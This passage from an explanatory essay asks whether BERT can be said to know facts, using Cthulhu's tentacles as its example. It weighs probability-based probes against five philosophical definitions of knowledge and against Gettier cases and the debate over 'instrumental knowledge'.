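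A model that knows Cthulhu has tentacles in a story should also treat Cthulhu as fictional. A tester could compare the probabilities of "fictional" and "living" in "Cthulhu is a ____ creature" and "The giant squid is a ____ creature". BERT would probably do well, because encyclopedia articles often introduce characters as "fictional". But "fictional" may be just another word that tends to appear near the name. The evidence would be better if the difference affected other predictions, so that BERT gave a higher probability to "biologists" in sentences about who studies squid and to "critics" in sentences about who studies Cthulhu.

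### Five definitions of knowledge

When Petroni and colleagues tested BERT on facts, they counted a fact as known if the right word ranked first. Philosophers usually require more. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, compare five definitions and consider how they might apply to language models. In simplified form, they would require the following of BERT:

| Knowledge is | To know that Cthulhu has tentacles, BERT would need |
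|---|---|
| True belief | A belief that Cthulhu has tentacles in the story |
| Justified true belief | The same belief, with good grounds for it |
| A basic state that we can't define as belief plus something else | To be in that state, which no single test can establish |
| True belief that comes from intellectual virtues | The belief, reached through qualities such as care and open-mindedness |
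| Accurate prediction | Correct predictions about Cthulhu in the relevant situations |

BERT clearly fails the definition based on virtues, because it has no motives to be careful or open-minded. The others are harder to judge.

If knowledge is true belief, the difficulty is deciding what would count as a belief. A probability of 0.06 for "tentacles" after "Cthulhu has many" doesn't mean that BERT is 6% confident that Cthulhu has tentacles, because much of the remaining probability goes to words like "names" and "followers", and Cthulhu can have those too. Comparing the probability of the sentence with that of its denial isn't enough either, since writers use positive sentences more often. One way to stop lucky guesses from counting as knowledge is to require that a belief fit with someone's other beliefs. BERT would probably fail this requirement because it has difficulty with "not". How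 much consistency to demand is a matter of judgment, since people don't accept every consequence of their beliefs either.

Justified true belief also requires good grounds. If that means being able to give reasons, BERT fails, because it can't cite Lovecraft to support a prediction. Some philosophers require only that the belief come from a reliable process. BERT's training might meet that condition for monsters that appear often in the training text, but probably not for obscure ones.

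Even a justified belief can be true by luck, as Edmund Gettier argued in 1963, and most philosophers agree that such a belief isn't knowledge. Suppose BERT predicted "tentacles" after "Cthulhu" only because the name looks strange, and did the same for the made-up name Vorthag. It would be right about Cthulhu by luck. Comparing Cthulhu with made-up names measures the strength of an association, and also removes this kind of luck as a reason for denying that the association is knowledge.

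If knowledge is accurate prediction, BERT has a much better chance of having it. BERT would know that Cthulhu has tentacles if the name made "tentacles" a more probable prediction in many phrasings and other names did not. But someone still has to decide which sentences are relevant. BERT might pass a test made up only of positive sentences but fail if the test included "Cthulhu does not have ____".

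The philosopher L. A. Paul and the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", which a model gains by learning to predict words, and ask how far this overlaps with people's "worldly" knowledge. Goddu, Noë and Thompson's *LLMs don’t know anything* summarizes the proposal as the claim that appropriate outputs are evidence that a model has inferred the structure of its task, which may in turn reflect real things and processes. BERT could easily have instrumental knowledge of Cthulhu. It is less clear what worldly knowledge of Cthulhu would be, because there is no real monster for the model's structure to reflect. It would presumably have to be knowledge of the story as a story, including who wrote it and what it describes.

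Goddu and colleagues object that this proposal treats language models as agents when they are only models. A chart of the Pacific can show every island's position without knowing where any of them is. The objection is reasonable against the claim that BERT knows about Cthulhu, but not against the claim that it associates Cthulhu with tentacles. If writers often mention the two together, an accurate model of their writing should link them, whether or not it knows anything.
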